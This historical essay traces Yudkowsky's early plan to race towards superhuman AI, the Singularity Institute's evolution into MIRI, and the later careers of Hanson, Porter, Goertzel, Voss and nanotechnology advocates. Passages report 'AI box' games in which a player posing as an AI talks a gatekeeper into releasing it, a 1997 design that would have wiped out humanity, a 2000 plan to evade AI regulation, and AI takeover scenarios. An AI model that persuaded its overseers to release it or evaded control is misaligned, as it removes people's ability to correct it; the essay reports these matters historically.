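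Yudkowsky replied that the fastest path was also the most probable one, because civilisation might not last. He said that if the Singularity had not happened by 2035, it never would. He thought that with the right group he could probably make enough money to get there in "five years max", and said he was waiting only because he wanted another six months or so to become better known before looking for companions and venture capital. Freeman also worried that people revived from cryonics might be no more than pets. Yudkowsky answered that "Powers", his word for superhuman minds, would be ethical, and that he was more certain of this than of the sun rising tomorrow.

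The argument for rushing depended on that certainty, because if a superhuman mind is bound to be good, it doesn't matter who builds the first one or how carefully.

### The race with nanotechnology

In 1997 or 1998, Yudkowsky found a new reason to hurry during an argument about whether people could defend themselves against nanotechnological weapons. Some of his fellow enthusiasts expected defence to be easy, with impregnable walls of diamond. He replied that diamond does not stop a nuclear weapon, and that nobody could even keep computer networks secure. By the end of the argument he had noticed, for the first time, that all intelligent life from Earth might be at risk. He concluded that AI had to arrive before nanotechnology, so he should build it as fast as possible, as he had already intended. In *Raised in Technophilia* he treats this as a missed chance to rethink everything.

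In March 1999 Yudkowsky told the list that humanity had at most a 30% chance of surviving. He thought 2020 was the most realistic date for a seed AI to become superhuman, but he expected a nanotechnological war before 2015. On his most optimistic estimate, his own project could succeed in 2006, while the war could start as early as 2003. He thought a human would need far more advanced nanotechnology to become the first superhuman mind, and that the most realistic date for this was 2040. He therefore said he could not be choosy about the kind of Singularity he got.

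*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) explains how he arrived at such dates. For each technology, he estimated when it would arrive if the world carried on at its current pace and none of the others came first. For nanotechnology, he began with Drexler's estimate of 2015, which *Wired* had quoted in 1995. After allowing for progress since then, he put his median estimate at 2012, and later at 2010 or earlier. He expected AI in 2020, about ten years after nanotechnology, but thought money and programmers could speed it up fairly easily. He expected the copying of human minds into computers in 2040, thirty years after nanotechnology, and thought it would be harder to speed up.

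His target of 2010, with 2005 preferable, came from this comparison. It was the date by which he thought AI had to be ready, and he wrote that it was not the most likely date, so missing it doesn't refute a prediction the way missing Kurzweil's 2029 would. He also made predictions, and he later explained that one of them began as a guess of about 2008 to 2015. He had moved both ends outward until the Singularity seemed unlikely to fall outside the range, which gave the dates he published, 2005 to 2020. Widening a range is a sensible precaution against overconfidence, but he did not widen it enough.

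| When stated | What was to happen | Date | Kind of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1996 | Singularity, with the right group | Within five years | Boast about what he could do |
| November 1996 | Singularity | By 2035 or never | Outer limit |
| March 1999 | Seed AI becomes superhuman | 2020 | Most realistic estimate |
| March 1999 | Nanotechnological war | Before 2015 | Most realistic estimate |
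| January 2000 | Completion of his project | 2010, preferably 2005 | Target |
| Recalled some years later | Singularity | 2008 to 2015, published as 2005 to 2020 | Forecast |

Den Otter, a list member who wanted to become superhuman himself, immediately pointed out a weakness in the argument for racing. He replied in March 1999 that Yudkowsky overestimated nanotechnology, which he considered a fairly dumb tool in the hands of fairly dumb people, and underestimated the danger from minds far beyond human intelligence.

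Invented numbers show how much depended on this disagreement. Let *a* be the chance that AI arrives before nanotechnology, *q* the chance that the first superhuman AI kills everyone, and *r* the chance that people survive if nanotechnology comes first. Their overall chance of survival is

*a*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *a*)*r*

Suppose *r* is 10% and a determined AI project raises *a* from 30% to 60%. If superhuman AI is always kind, *q* is zero and the project raises the chance of survival from 37% to 64%. If *q* is 95%, the project lowers that chance from 8.5% to 7%. Racing helps only if superhuman AI is less dangerous than nanotechnology, and the formula makes racing look better than it is because it leaves out the mistakes people make in a hurry. By 1999 Yudkowsky no longer claimed to be certain that *q* was zero, and wrote only that AI minds were not clearly more likely to be hostile than superhuman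 minds that had started out as people.

Den Otter himself proposed building a colony on Mars and delaying the Singularity at almost any cost until he could be the one to transcend. Lyle Burkhead, a sceptic on the list, told them that they were as out of touch with reality as the Scientologists. Yudkowsky agreed with Burkhead about Mars, but defended his own estimates. He said that a 1% chance of the Earth's destruction was obvious, and asked why it shouldn't be 10%, 70% or 95%. This shows that the chance could be high, but gives no reason to think that it was. In the same message he agreed that Extropianism was not about making money, but said that being a Singularitarian was about making money for the present.

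### Fourteen stages and $100,000

Yudkowsky announced *The Plan to Singularity* to the Extropians list on New Year's Day 2000 (Yudkowsky 2000, *SITE*). The plan was 403 kilobytes, roughly the length of a book. He wrote that he intended to spend his life making it real.

At this point he did not think he could build a seed AI with a few friends. He wrote that a true mind was too complex for any single project with realistic funding. He proposed to spread the work across an industry, much as Linux had grown from a free operating system into a business employing people everywhere. Volunteers would develop a free AI architecture called Aicore and a new programming language called Flare. The first products would be modest tools that helped programmers find errors and write software more cheaply. Computing made up half of American capital spending, so he expected companies to adopt the tools for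 the savings and to pay for improvements that the project could share. His model was Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that had produced some original results in game-playing and chip design.

The technical timeline had fourteen stages. It began with a first version of Flare, passed through a compiler able to improve itself, and ended with "Transcendence", probably on rented supercomputers. A charity would pay for the early software and give the project a legal home. Yudkowsky's best guess was that about $100,000 would start the work and having $300,000 available would ensure at least three years of it. The money would pay for two programmers, one working on Flare and Yudkowsky working on Aicore. With no money, three part-time volunteers could begin slowly, but he would soon have to cut his hours drastically unless somebody funded him.

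Yudkowsky also planned for what could go wrong. If nanotechnology came before AI, his best idea was to have a seed AI already designed, so that the enormous computing power nanotechnology would bring could make up for the AI's stupidity. He considered refuges in space and a store of AI research in Australia that might survive a nuclear war. If governments tried to regulate AI, he thought Singularitarians should oppose the rules and, if that failed, evade them, moving the project to Australia or even China if necessary.

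Yudkowsky was extremely reluctant to found the charity himself. The founder would have to call foundations, file tax returns and manage people, and he wrote that the personality traits for founding an organisation "are not mine". He asked readers to contact him if they knew somebody better.

### What the Singularity Institute built

Brian Atkins, Sabine Stoeckel (later Sabine Atkins) and Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* on the Timelines wiki. Brian Atkins supplied the early money. The institute told the American tax authorities that its purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". It received tax-exempt status in April 2001 and could then accept donations.

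Within six weeks of the founding, Yudkowsky marked large parts of his plan obsolete. He now thought that a private research team might design a seed AI in three stages, without an open-source movement or an AI industry. He attributed the change to a better understanding of seed AI, set out in a new version of his technical essay, *Coding a Transhuman AI*. The following January, he told Fehlinger that he had also lowered his estimate of the computing power needed, and that a cluster of ordinary computers seemed enough. These were theoretical arguments, made before the institute had announced any software project. There is reason to be wary of them, because they also reduced the task to about the size of the organisation he had just helped to found. He kept the old strategy as a fallback in case the problem proved harder.

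Even the smaller version needed more money than he had. In about 2001 he wrote that he would have a reasonable chance of reaching the Singularity in 2005 if someone gave him $100 million a year. He also wrote that the institute hoped to finish in about 2008. Its fundraising campaign in the winter of 2005 to 2006 had a target of $100,000, which the investor Peter Thiel matched. In another campaign five years later, Edwin Evans and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, offered to match up to $125,000 in donations.

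In July 2001, the institute announced that a programmer called Dmitriy Myshkin was leading work on Flare, a programming language that was the first of the plan's fourteen stages. It cancelled Flare in 2003. Nothing in the institute's record resembles a working seed AI or a commercial product that might have paid for one.

The plan did produce writing, including *Creating Friendly AI* (June 2001) and *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (April 2002), Yudkowsky's account of how minds work. He also ran "AI box" experiments, in which he played an AI trying to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing it. He won three games between 2002 and 2005, but wrote in *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!* (2008) that he had also lost two games with higher stakes and then stopped playing. Games against volunteers prove little about real machines, but his wins fit his growing belief that people could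 not rely on keeping such a machine contained.

Yudkowsky had been right that the institute needed somebody else to run it. In April 2003 he was still saying it needed an executive director, and it didn't announce one, Tyler Emerson, until March 2004. The institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005, because he had always hoped to find donors in Silicon Valley, and held the first Singularity Summit at Stanford in 2006. In 2009 it lost $118,803 to theft, more than he had once thought it would cost to start the project.

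### "I'm not ready"

Yudkowsky gave up his belief that superhuman minds would be good over about two years. By his account, he first began to doubt it because of an ethical concern about his funder. *That Tiny Note of Discord* (Yudkowsky 2008) describes the argument behind the belief, which he had thought was close to a proof. If life has a meaning, a superintelligence will understand it better than people do and act on it. If life has no meaning, nothing is right or wrong, so the outcome doesn't matter. The argument concluded that building a superintelligence is the right thing to do if anything is.

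In 2000 Yudkowsky realized that people might prefer not to die even if life were meaningless. Atkins, who was funding the institute, would surely prefer to live, and Yudkowsky did not want to take his money for a project that ignored that preference. He decided to add a fallback, a morality that programmers could write into the AI in case it found no purpose of its own. This seemingly small change required him to work out in technical detail how a machine could have any morality at all, which he had never tried to do.

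In *The Singularitarian Principles*, revised in April 2001, Yudkowsky (2000) wrote that he had once been sure that superintelligence meant superior ethics. He still thought this was probably true, but no longer knew whether such ethics would look like kindness to a human. He could imagine superintelligences breaking people up for spare atoms, and wrote that if they did, they might be right. He still wanted to begin programming as soon as the institute had enough money.

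Yudkowsky says in *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008) that a science-fiction story he never finished ended the plan. He had been thinking of intelligence and natural selection as opposites, because intelligence has foresight and natural selection is blind. The story also needed a mindless physical effect that forced certain events to happen. Looking for what all three had in common, he arrived at the idea of an optimisation process, which is anything that steers the future into a small part of what is possible. A machine of this kind needs a model of which actions lead to which outcomes, and a rule for ranking the outcomes. Nothing in the model makes the rule a good one, so with a different rule the same machine would steer just as effectively towards something worthless.

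He then looked back at the AI he had designed in 1997. He concluded that, as far as the design made sense, the AI would have wiped out humanity while turning everything within its reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stores of energy with no use. The likely reason is that a machine still searching for its purpose would gather whatever might serve any purpose.

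*The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky 2008) dates this realisation to late 2002. He had always said he was ready to write code and lacked only funding. Now he had to say he did not know how to do it, which he found humiliating because AI researchers gave credit for working programs, or at least for a company about to write some. He refused to tell himself that he had almost destroyed the world, because that would have flattered him. He also refused to excuse himself on the grounds that he had never had code to run, because he had fully intended to write it.

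Yudkowsky's account is plausible, but it may be neater than the events were. He wrote it to teach readers how to change their minds, and he admits in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that he was unsure of the order of events and the years, and that people who were present had already corrected him once. His public update of April 2003 still asked for "extremely bright programmers". He may have wanted them for later, once he knew what to build, and he planned a book on rationality to attract them. That book seems to have become the long series of blog posts that includes this account.

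### Would safety first mean finishing last?

Readers of *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* criticized the new strategy in the comments. Shane Legg, an AI researcher who co-founded DeepMind two years later, argued that someone who tried to solve the safety problem without a concrete design for an AI would probably miss important things. He also argued that making AI safe would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a group that insisted on doing both would be overtaken by someone who did not, and the slower group's work would be unlikely to affect humanity's future.

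Yudkowsky replied that safety could not be added to a finished machine, and that "Do the right thing" was the whole design problem. He said the people urging him to hurry had not understood even the basic difficulties he had already found. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, argued that there is no benefit in being first to build a machine that kills everybody. Legg was not persuaded. He wrote that the institute was one small group among many, and had chosen a harder version of the problem while allowing itself fewer methods.

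Legg was right about who would lead AI development. Large companies, including his own, built the leading AI systems, and the institute did not. This doesn't settle the argument, because Yudkowsky claimed that such a race would end badly for everyone, including the winner. One commenter replied to Legg that if he was correct, "then we're all doomed", which is close to what the institute now believes.

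Other critics wanted something they could check, and one asked for a formal definition of "Friendly" or any quantitative argument. Ben Goertzel, then the institute's own director of research, remarked that studying AI because one doesn't yet know how to build it was already called theoretical AI research, and that plenty of academics did it. In his teens, Yudkowsky had dismissed academic AI as a sick, dead field. In *My Best and Worst Mistake* (Yudkowsky 2008), he accepts that this was an error that kept him from useful mathematics, although it also led him to read widely about psychology, evolution and the brain.

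### From building AI to trying to stop it

The institute changed direction more slowly than its founder. Its declared purpose remained the creation of a Friendly AI until 2006, and in 2007 it added support for a community of researchers. In 2008, about six years after Yudkowsky decided he was not ready to write code, the institute gave a grant to help found OpenCog, Goertzel's open-source attempt to build a general AI. The institute lost interest in the project after Emerson left, and Goertzel stepped down in 2010. The institute's declared purpose that year included improving humanity's chance of surviving future technology.

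Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) that reducing the risk of human extinction was a promising cause, but that withholding money from the institute would probably serve the institute's mission better than donating. Its managers were already trying to reform it. Luke Muehlhauser, who had become executive director in November 2011, sold the Singularity Summit, and in January 2013 the institute took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. That spring it turned to mathematical research on making AI safe, but its purpose from 2013 to 2015 still included building a superhuman AI with humane goals, "as necessary".

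By 2024, MIRI had largely given up hope that the research would succeed in time. The *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* describes policy and communications as likely higher priorities than research. A footnote reports that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who succeeded Muehlhauser, believe that people at their present level of ability should not attempt to align a superhuman AI. They think people should first make humans more intelligent and leave the problem to those enhanced humans. In 2000, Yudkowsky had rejected enhancing human intelligence as too slow to arrive before nanotechnology.

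MIRI now calls for all AI development to stop until someone has solved the problem. It acknowledges on its history page that its founders' goal was to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI, while in its 2024 update it says it has always aimed to make the long-term future go well. Both descriptions are fair, because the founders thought acceleration was how to make it go well. The method has since reversed, and Yudkowsky, who was once ready to move his project abroad to escape regulation, now wants governments to enforce a halt.

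### How the choice aged

The early forecasts were wrong. No seed AI had taken over by 2010 or 2020, and no nanotechnological war broke out before 2015. The mistaken war forecast did more damage to the plan, because fear of that war had made rushing to build AI seem safer than waiting. Without the war, waiting would have allowed more time to build it.

The original project failed too, and Yudkowsky later considered this fortunate. It cost little by the standards of technology companies and did no known harm, mainly because nobody came close to making it work. He can take credit for abandoning the design, though the project would have failed anyway because of Flare and the shortage of funds.

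Yudkowsky himself did far better than a teenager without a diploma could have expected. His blog posts, meant to attract talented programmers, drew a large readership and led him to found the community site LessWrong in 2009. His Harry Potter novel, published in instalments from 2010, introduced several of the institute's larger donors to it. By 2009, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's leading AI textbook cited him on Friendly AI. By 2024, he had given a TED talk and argued in *Time* for shutting down AI development. In 2000 he had not planned to become a writer or to warn about AI, and very little of his success in those roles depended on his early designs or dates.

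His influence on the field is harder to measure. MIRI describes itself as the first organisation to work on aligning superhuman AI as a technical problem. Timelines' *Timeline of AI safety* also places the institute at the start of the period when such organisations appeared, though some of the later ones might have existed without it. Funders eventually took it seriously. Open Philanthropy, a GiveWell offshoot that Karnofsky helped to lead, had given it over $14.7 million by July 2022, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's page *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Some people who knew the institute's arguments, including Legg and Dario Amodei, went on to build the kind of systems it warned about. Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, joined a 2011 phone call between Karnofsky and Tallinn about whether the institute deserved support. These cases don't show that the institute caused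 anyone to build AI, but hearing its warnings early clearly did not deter either man. MIRI says its own efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency".

People also disagree about whether Yudkowsky's early errors should count against his present warnings, a question *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* discusses at length. He has disowned the early work, writing that readers should regard anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person who also happens to be named" Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose opinions he does not share. In an older notice on his homepage, he called most of it horrifically obsolete and described work from 2002 and 2003 as "an iffy call".

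Yudkowsky also does not present his career as a model. He counted a surprising number of times he had done something right for the wrong reason. In *My Best and Worst Mistake*, he warned readers that the evidence was biased, because they would probably never have heard of him if he had run into a true dead end.

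## How did other careers chosen on early AI and nanotechnology forecasts turn out?

Most of the people whose careers are best documented ended up in decent work, but seldom the work they had expected from the forecasts. Robin Hanson joined the AI boom of the 1980s and became a professor only after starting again at 34. Mitchell Porter spent decades on projects that nobody would fund. Ben Goertzel and Peter Voss have run AI companies since around 2000 but have not built the general intelligence they were aiming for. Several leading nanotechnologists moved into other fields. These cases are biased evidence, as Yudkowsky warned about his own career.

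### Robin Hanson joins the AI boom

Hanson was a sceptic by the time he organised the 1998 debate on Vinge's essay, but he had started out as a believer. In 1982 or 1983 he was a graduate student at the University of Chicago, where he had moved from philosophy of science into physics. In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Robin Hanson on Predicting the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he recalls finding Douglas Lenat's articles in the physics library. They were about Eurisko, the program that Yudkowsky later took as his model. The press was reporting that AI would soon radically change the economy and people's jobs. Hanson, who describes his younger self as naive and impressionable, roughly believed it.

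He had also read Ted Nelson, who wanted to publish documents as hypertext, with links between them, years before the World Wide Web. People in Silicon Valley seemed to be building both futures, so he went there in 1984.

Hanson left graduate school for a career in AI with master's degrees in physics and philosophy instead of a doctorate. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, a reply to a magazine's survey of experts in the early 2020s, he explains that new demonstrations had surprised him, so he concluded that AI must be close to exceeding humans at most kinds of thinking. This reasoning is weak because his surprise showed only that he had expected less of AI, not how far it still had to go.

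Robin Hanson spent nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA, according to George Mason University's *Robin D. Hanson*. He told Oliver in *Robin Hanson, interview* that research programmers support the researchers and rank near the bottom of a prestigious laboratory. The pay was decent and his life was stable, but he kept feeling that he had unused potential. While at NASA, he sat in on economics and computer science classes at Stanford without paying, partly to find out what other fields were like. He once accepted a place on a graduate programme in the social study of science but changed his mind a day later.

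At 34, he began a doctorate at the California Institute of Technology, with a two-year-old and a newborn at home. His wife, a therapist in private practice, did not want him to give up his job, and she would lose all her clients if they moved. He persuaded her by telling her how desperate he was. Most people who start a doctorate are never offered a tenure-track job, and he knew the odds were against him. He worked harder than the 22-year-olds around him because he had put his family's financial security at risk. He now teaches economics at George Mason University and says he got lucky.

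Hanson therefore lost more time than money by acting on the forecast. If he had stayed in Chicago, he might have finished a doctorate in his twenties, but he changed fields often and might have left for some other reason. He took a bigger risk nine years later when he corrected course, which no AI forecast required him to do.

The other forecast that drew him to California, about hypertext, turned out better. The Web spread from about 1994, ten years after he had gone looking for something like it. The forecast also led him to Xanadu, Nelson's hypertext project, where he helped design an internal prediction market in 1990. Such markets, in which people bet on future events, became a large part of his academic work.

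### Why Hanson came to expect a long wait

Hanson says he learned his lesson. Impressive demonstrations have appeared every decade since 1950, and each time many people thought human-level AI was close. He thinks people misjudge how far off it is because their own minds feel simple to them, when a mind is far more complex than introspection reveals.

On the podcast, Hanson turned this into a rough statistical argument. Bursts of excitement about AI or automation have come about every thirty years, by his count in the 1910s, 1930s, 1960s, 1980s and 2010s. An outsider can't easily judge a dispute between a few passionate advocates who know all the details and many sceptics who have other things to do. But if advocates have announced the same thing five times and been wrong, he suggested, the chance that they are right this time may be no more than one in five. He accepted that a one-in-five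 chance could still deserve attention.

If a new boom comes every thirty years and each has a one-in-five chance of succeeding, it takes about three booms, or ninety years, before success becomes more likely than not. Hanson's own estimates are similar, although he does not derive them this way. The present boom would still have a 20% chance, which is substantial for anyone planning a career. The calculation also depends on how many booms there have been. Hanson counted them slightly differently in 2019, and a list that begins before electronic computers existed includes people who were making a rather different prediction.

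Hanson made a more detailed case in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in September 2019, when he thought human-level AI was at least a century away and perhaps several. Some years earlier he had asked AI practitioners how much progress they thought their fields had made, and estimated how long the rest would take at the same pace. A field that had come a tenth of the way in twenty years, for example, would need another 180. Researchers asked directly for a date tend to say forty or fifty years, but Hanson distrusts those answers. Surveys that asked when most people would lose their jobs got dates perhaps twice as far off as surveys that asked when computers would be able to do nearly everything, and he thought the two dates should be close.

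AI could still arrive early even if the average wait is two centuries, so Hanson also needed an argument about what he calls lumpiness, meaning how far progress comes in a few big jumps. If everything depends on one breakthrough that is equally likely in any year, a 200-year average wait implies a chance of about 0.5% a year, or 14% over thirty years. If AI instead needs a hundred advances, one after another, each taking two years on average, the total will usually fall within about twenty years of 200, and the chance of finishing in the first thirty is practically zero.

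Hanson thinks the second picture is closer to the truth. The most-cited papers in any academic field receive only a small fraction of its citations, and the best locomotives became faster and more efficient mostly in small steps. When the program AlphaGo beat the best human players of the board game Go, he saw it as a bigger step than usual but no bigger than others in the history of computing.

No one can work out from the argument how many of the hundred advances researchers have already made. If they have made ninety-five, the remaining wait is ten years, however smooth the progress. To judge the number, Hanson relied on people with long and broad experience of AI research, and in 2019 he said he would be very surprised to find one who thought the field was almost there. In 2026 a good number of them think so, including people who run the leading laboratories. On the evidence Hanson considered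 most reliable, his estimate now looks much too late. He was appealing to experienced researchers as a check on enthusiasts, which weakens the possible reply that enthusiasts talked this way in every boom.

Hanson's career is also weak evidence about when advanced AI will arrive. He joined a boom that failed and came away distrusting booms. Someone who left a physics degree for AI in 2012 would have learned the opposite lesson, also from a single case. Hanson's experience supports the narrower lesson that a newcomer's amazement at a demonstration is a poor reason to leave a degree unfinished.

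### What Hanson says now

In his reply to the magazine, Hanson put his median date for human-level AI at about 2150. He was "pretty sure" it would not come within thirty years, and was happy to bet on it. One of his reasons was that AI accounted for a very small share of what the world pays for work, far less than ordinary computers, which accounted for less than other machines and much less than people. He thought the time to worry would be when that share became high. He still expected an enormous change eventually, because a typical factory produces goods worth its own cost in a few months. Once factories could also make the workers, he thought, the economy could double every few months.

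Hanson told Hanania in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* that he gives less than a 1% chance to the scenario Yudkowsky fears, in which one AI improves itself so fast that it takes over and ends the world. He reasons that innovations nearly always spread through the world in small steps, and that no single firm or city has ever outgrown all the others at once.

Hanson's explanation for the delay has changed. In Info-Tech's *Robin Hanson*, an interview from about 2026, he says he has come to fear, and perhaps expect, that the society of human brains emulated on computers he described in *The Age of Em* (2016) will arrive later than he had hoped. He now worries less about the difficulty of the technology than about the civilisation that has to produce it. Three centuries ago the world had hundreds of thousands of small peasant cultures, and those with harmful habits tended to shrink while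 others grew. Today there are only a few large cultures, which change quickly, and Hanson thinks they face too little competition to weed out their mistakes. He expects the present civilisation to peak and decline, and another to develop the technology later.

This worry is surprising in 2026, when most people who discuss AI ask whether it is coming too fast. It is also hard to check, because the decline he describes would take generations.

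Hanson's practical advice is much more cautious than what he did at 25. He recommends holding many kinds of assets, and points to landowners in the Industrial Revolution who kept their rural land when they could have bought shares in the new factories. He advises families to spread their members across different professions, industries and countries, so that some will be among the winners. In *Robots Took Most Jobs Insurance*, on Overcoming Bias, he proposes a plan for people who have little besides their wages. A seller would divide a broad investment fund into two claims. One would pay out only if automation suddenly took most jobs before a certain date, and the other only if it did not. Workers would buy the first and sceptical investors the second.

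The plan is attractive because the worker and the investor don't need to agree on a timeline. Hanson estimates that insuring a $30,000 job against a 1% annual risk would cost about $300 a year. At a fair price, though, $300 buys a payout of $30,000, which replaces only one year's wages. A person who never worked again would need much more cover, unless the fund had risen sharply by then.

### Mitchell Porter's unpaid projects

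Porter, who is nearly 55, has been a transhumanist since his teens in the late 1980s and joined the movement's online discussions in the 1990s. He wanted to help bring about the future transhumanists hoped for, but did not count on it arriving in a particular year. He was academically promising and wrote and spoke well, so he had reason to think he could help.

Porter gave up an ordinary career. He lived in shared houses, worked for money for as few hours as he could, and spent the rest of his time on ideas that mattered to him. He compares it to the life of a graduate student, without the degree. He tried several times to find backing. In 2007 he proposed a doctorate on "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's idea that a superhuman AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. Porter wanted to study it for simple minds living inside a cellular automaton,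 a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules. Academics found this too far out. He also hoped to gradually build a national movement for life extension, but says better-placed opportunists shut him out and then wasted the chance. His lasting successes were all unpaid online projects.

Porter regrets that he has no series of achievements to build on. Whenever he attempts something important, he is still mostly starting from scratch.

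He offers several causes. He did not come from the middle class and had no relatives in universities or the professions, so he had no contacts to fall back on and no example of steady work to follow. He also grew up with the early internet, where people gave their work away, and he thinks a more careerist or even capitalist attitude would have left him with more options. He takes some of the blame himself. He believes he could have got the doctorate or started the political party with enough persistence, but he felt these were gaps somebody ought to fill, not what he most wanted from life. When the first attempt failed, he went back to his private projects. He attributes the rest to society not wanting what he was offering, and does not cite a wrong date as a cause.

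This is Porter's own account of his disappointments, and the opportunists might describe the episode differently. But his explanation fits the dates. In 2007 hardly anyone would pay for research into the goals of future AI. Within ten years several foundations would, but by then a young researcher with a conventional degree had a better chance of getting the money than Porter, who was in his forties and didn't have one, so he gained no advantage from having picked an important subject early.

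Porter remains committed to the cause. He now uses AI as an adviser and collaborator on the difficult things he wants to do, and expects it to surpass humans at every kind of mental work very soon. He thinks it may then take over running civilisation, and he is concentrating on making that turn out well for people. He also mourns a world in which people had to pursue their dreams unaided, most of them without success.

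### Ben Goertzel and Peter Voss start companies

Goertzel earned a doctorate in mathematics at 22 or 23 and taught at universities in the United States, New Zealand and Australia. He believed he understood the general design of a mind well enough to build one, and in 1997 he left academia to co-found a New York company with that aim, later called Webmind. It grew to over a hundred people during the dot-com boom, and along the way it offered products for sorting text and predicting financial markets. When the boom ended, investors stopped funding it, and Webmind closed in 2001.

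Goertzel and some of his colleagues started again almost immediately with a new company, Novamente. Its income came largely from contract work in applied AI, and it also made software for animals in virtual worlds. Goertzel gave his best-known estimate in a 2006 talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity (If We Really, Really Try)". No Singularity had happened by 2016, but the forecast was conditional, so he could always say that the world had not tried. In 2014 he published a book of essays with nearly the same title, which again gave ten years.

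Novamente's code became the starting point for OpenCog, the open-source project that the Singularity Institute helped fund. Goertzel later worked in Hong Kong on the software for the humanoid robot Sophia. In 2017 he co-founded SingularityNET, a marketplace for AI programs, which raised about $36 million by selling digital tokens. In early 2024 he thought human-level AI could plausibly arrive between 2027 and 2032. He is still developing a successor to OpenCog and still wants general AI to be decentralised, so that no single company or government controls it.

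Voss took a smaller personal risk because he had already made his money. An electronics engineer, he had built a business software company in South Africa and taken it public. He then spent several years studying intelligence and founded Adaptive AI near Los Angeles in 2001. He too thought human-level AI was years away, not decades. The firm's research led to SmartAction, a company that automated telephone calls for customer service departments. He later founded Aigo, which sells conversational assistants to businesses. Voss still promotes his own design for general intelligence, and argues that large language models are the wrong route because they can't keep learning from experience as a person does.

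Neither man built a general AI, and the most capable systems of 2026 draw little on either design. Both spent about twenty-five years on the problem they cared about most, largely by selling narrower products. Having to meet payroll with market forecasts or telephone software left their small firms less time to develop a theory of how minds work, and both founders had far less computing power than the large laboratories later used.

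Shane Legg, who later argued with Yudkowsky about safety, did better from the same idea. He worked for both Webmind and Adaptive AI when he was young, then took a doctorate and co-founded DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014. Legg had believed in general AI as early as almost anyone, but he left both firms with programming skills and contacts and wasn't tied to either founder's design.

### What happened to molecular nanotechnology?

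Drexler and the people around him and the Foresight Institute expected a machine they called an assembler, which would use tiny mechanical arms to press reactive molecules into place one after another and could build other assemblers. In 1995 Drexler estimated that it would arrive in 2015, well within the working life of a young chemist or programmer. Those who believed him could reasonably expect to take part in the most important industrial change in history, and some left conventional fields for one with few jobs and no products.

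The plan required machines that could copy themselves. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, so one arm placing a million atoms a second would need 1.6 billion years to assemble it. But if each machine builds a copy of itself, forty rounds of doubling turn one machine into about a trillion, and a trillion such arms could finish the gram in about fourteen hours. All of the promised wealth therefore depended on building the first assembler, and nobody had a tool precise enough to do it.

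In 1989 researchers at IBM spelled out the company's name by pushing 35 individual xenon atoms across a metal surface cooled to a few degrees above absolute zero. This impressed many people, as Eurisko had impressed Hanson. But xenon atoms barely stick to anything, and sliding them across a cold surface is much easier than building a strong three-dimensional part at useful speed.

Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, argued from 2001 that assemblers could never work as described. He said their fingers would themselves be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit around a reaction and control every atom in it, and too sticky to release the atoms they carried. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes, the protein factories in living cells, already guide chemical reactions by position. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water,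 which limits what they can make. In 2006, a US National Research Council committee concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast or how accurately such systems might work, and it recommended experiments. Its conclusion was less negative than Smalley's but gave no basis for predicting when assemblers would arrive.

The American government began a large nanotechnology programme in 2000, but most of its funds went to materials, electronics and ordinary chemistry at very small scales. J. Storrs Hall, who later ran the Foresight Institute for a time, blames this on established scientists who pushed Drexler's ideas aside to get the budget. He seems partly right, since few people ever received public money to attempt an assembler. But private money did not produce one either. Jim Von Ehr, who had become rich by selling a software company, founded Zyvex in Texas in 1997 to build assemblers.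 It ended up selling instruments for handling tiny samples under the microscope, as well as carbon nanotubes for strengthening materials.

In the 1970s Ralph Merkle helped invent public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key. He later worked on nanotechnology at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, and joined Zyvex in 1999. In 2003 he left to become a professor of computing at Georgia Tech, where cryptography was in demand. He was already famous in that field and could return to it after his years in nanotechnology. He also continued to design molecular tools and support cryonics.

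Drexler had less of an earlier career to return to, because he had made his name with nanotechnology. He stayed a writer and independent researcher, and later moved to Oxford, where he joined the Future of Humanity Institute. In *Radical Abundance* (2013) he still maintained that atomically precise manufacturing was feasible, and complained that the word "nanotechnology" had come to mean something else. By 2019 he was writing mainly about AI, and proposed developing it as a large collection of specialised services instead of a single agent with its own goals. Christine Peterson stayed with Foresight, which expanded to cover AI safety and longevity. Outside the field, she is known for suggesting the term "open source software" in 1998.

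Chemists have since learned to design new proteins, which Drexler recommended in 1981 as a route to molecular machines. Those who worked on this within biochemistry had salaries and publishable results throughout, and their careers did not depend on an assembler being built by 2015.

### Which careers aged well?

The accuracy of a forecast explains less about how these careers turned out than what each person could do for pay while waiting for it to come true. Hanson became a professor even though he was wrong about AI in 1984. Porter was right that the goals of AI would become an important problem, but has gained little from it.

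Hanson told Oliver that a young person is a seller and not a buyer, so someone who needs a job has to find out what other people will pay for before choosing among those things. He admits that he ignored this for years and did whatever interested him, but programming happened to be something that Lockheed and NASA wanted. Merkle had cryptography and Voss had a fortune, so neither depended on the forecast for an income. Porter's proposals had no buyer in 2007, and because he kept paid work to a minimum, he did not build skills or contacts that an employer would have recognised.

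Nine years of decent wages gave Hanson the stability to explore other options, and free classes nearby let him try other subjects before committing himself. Goertzel's contract work gave a company similar stability, though it slowed the research, and neither arrangement required anyone to believe in a predicted date.

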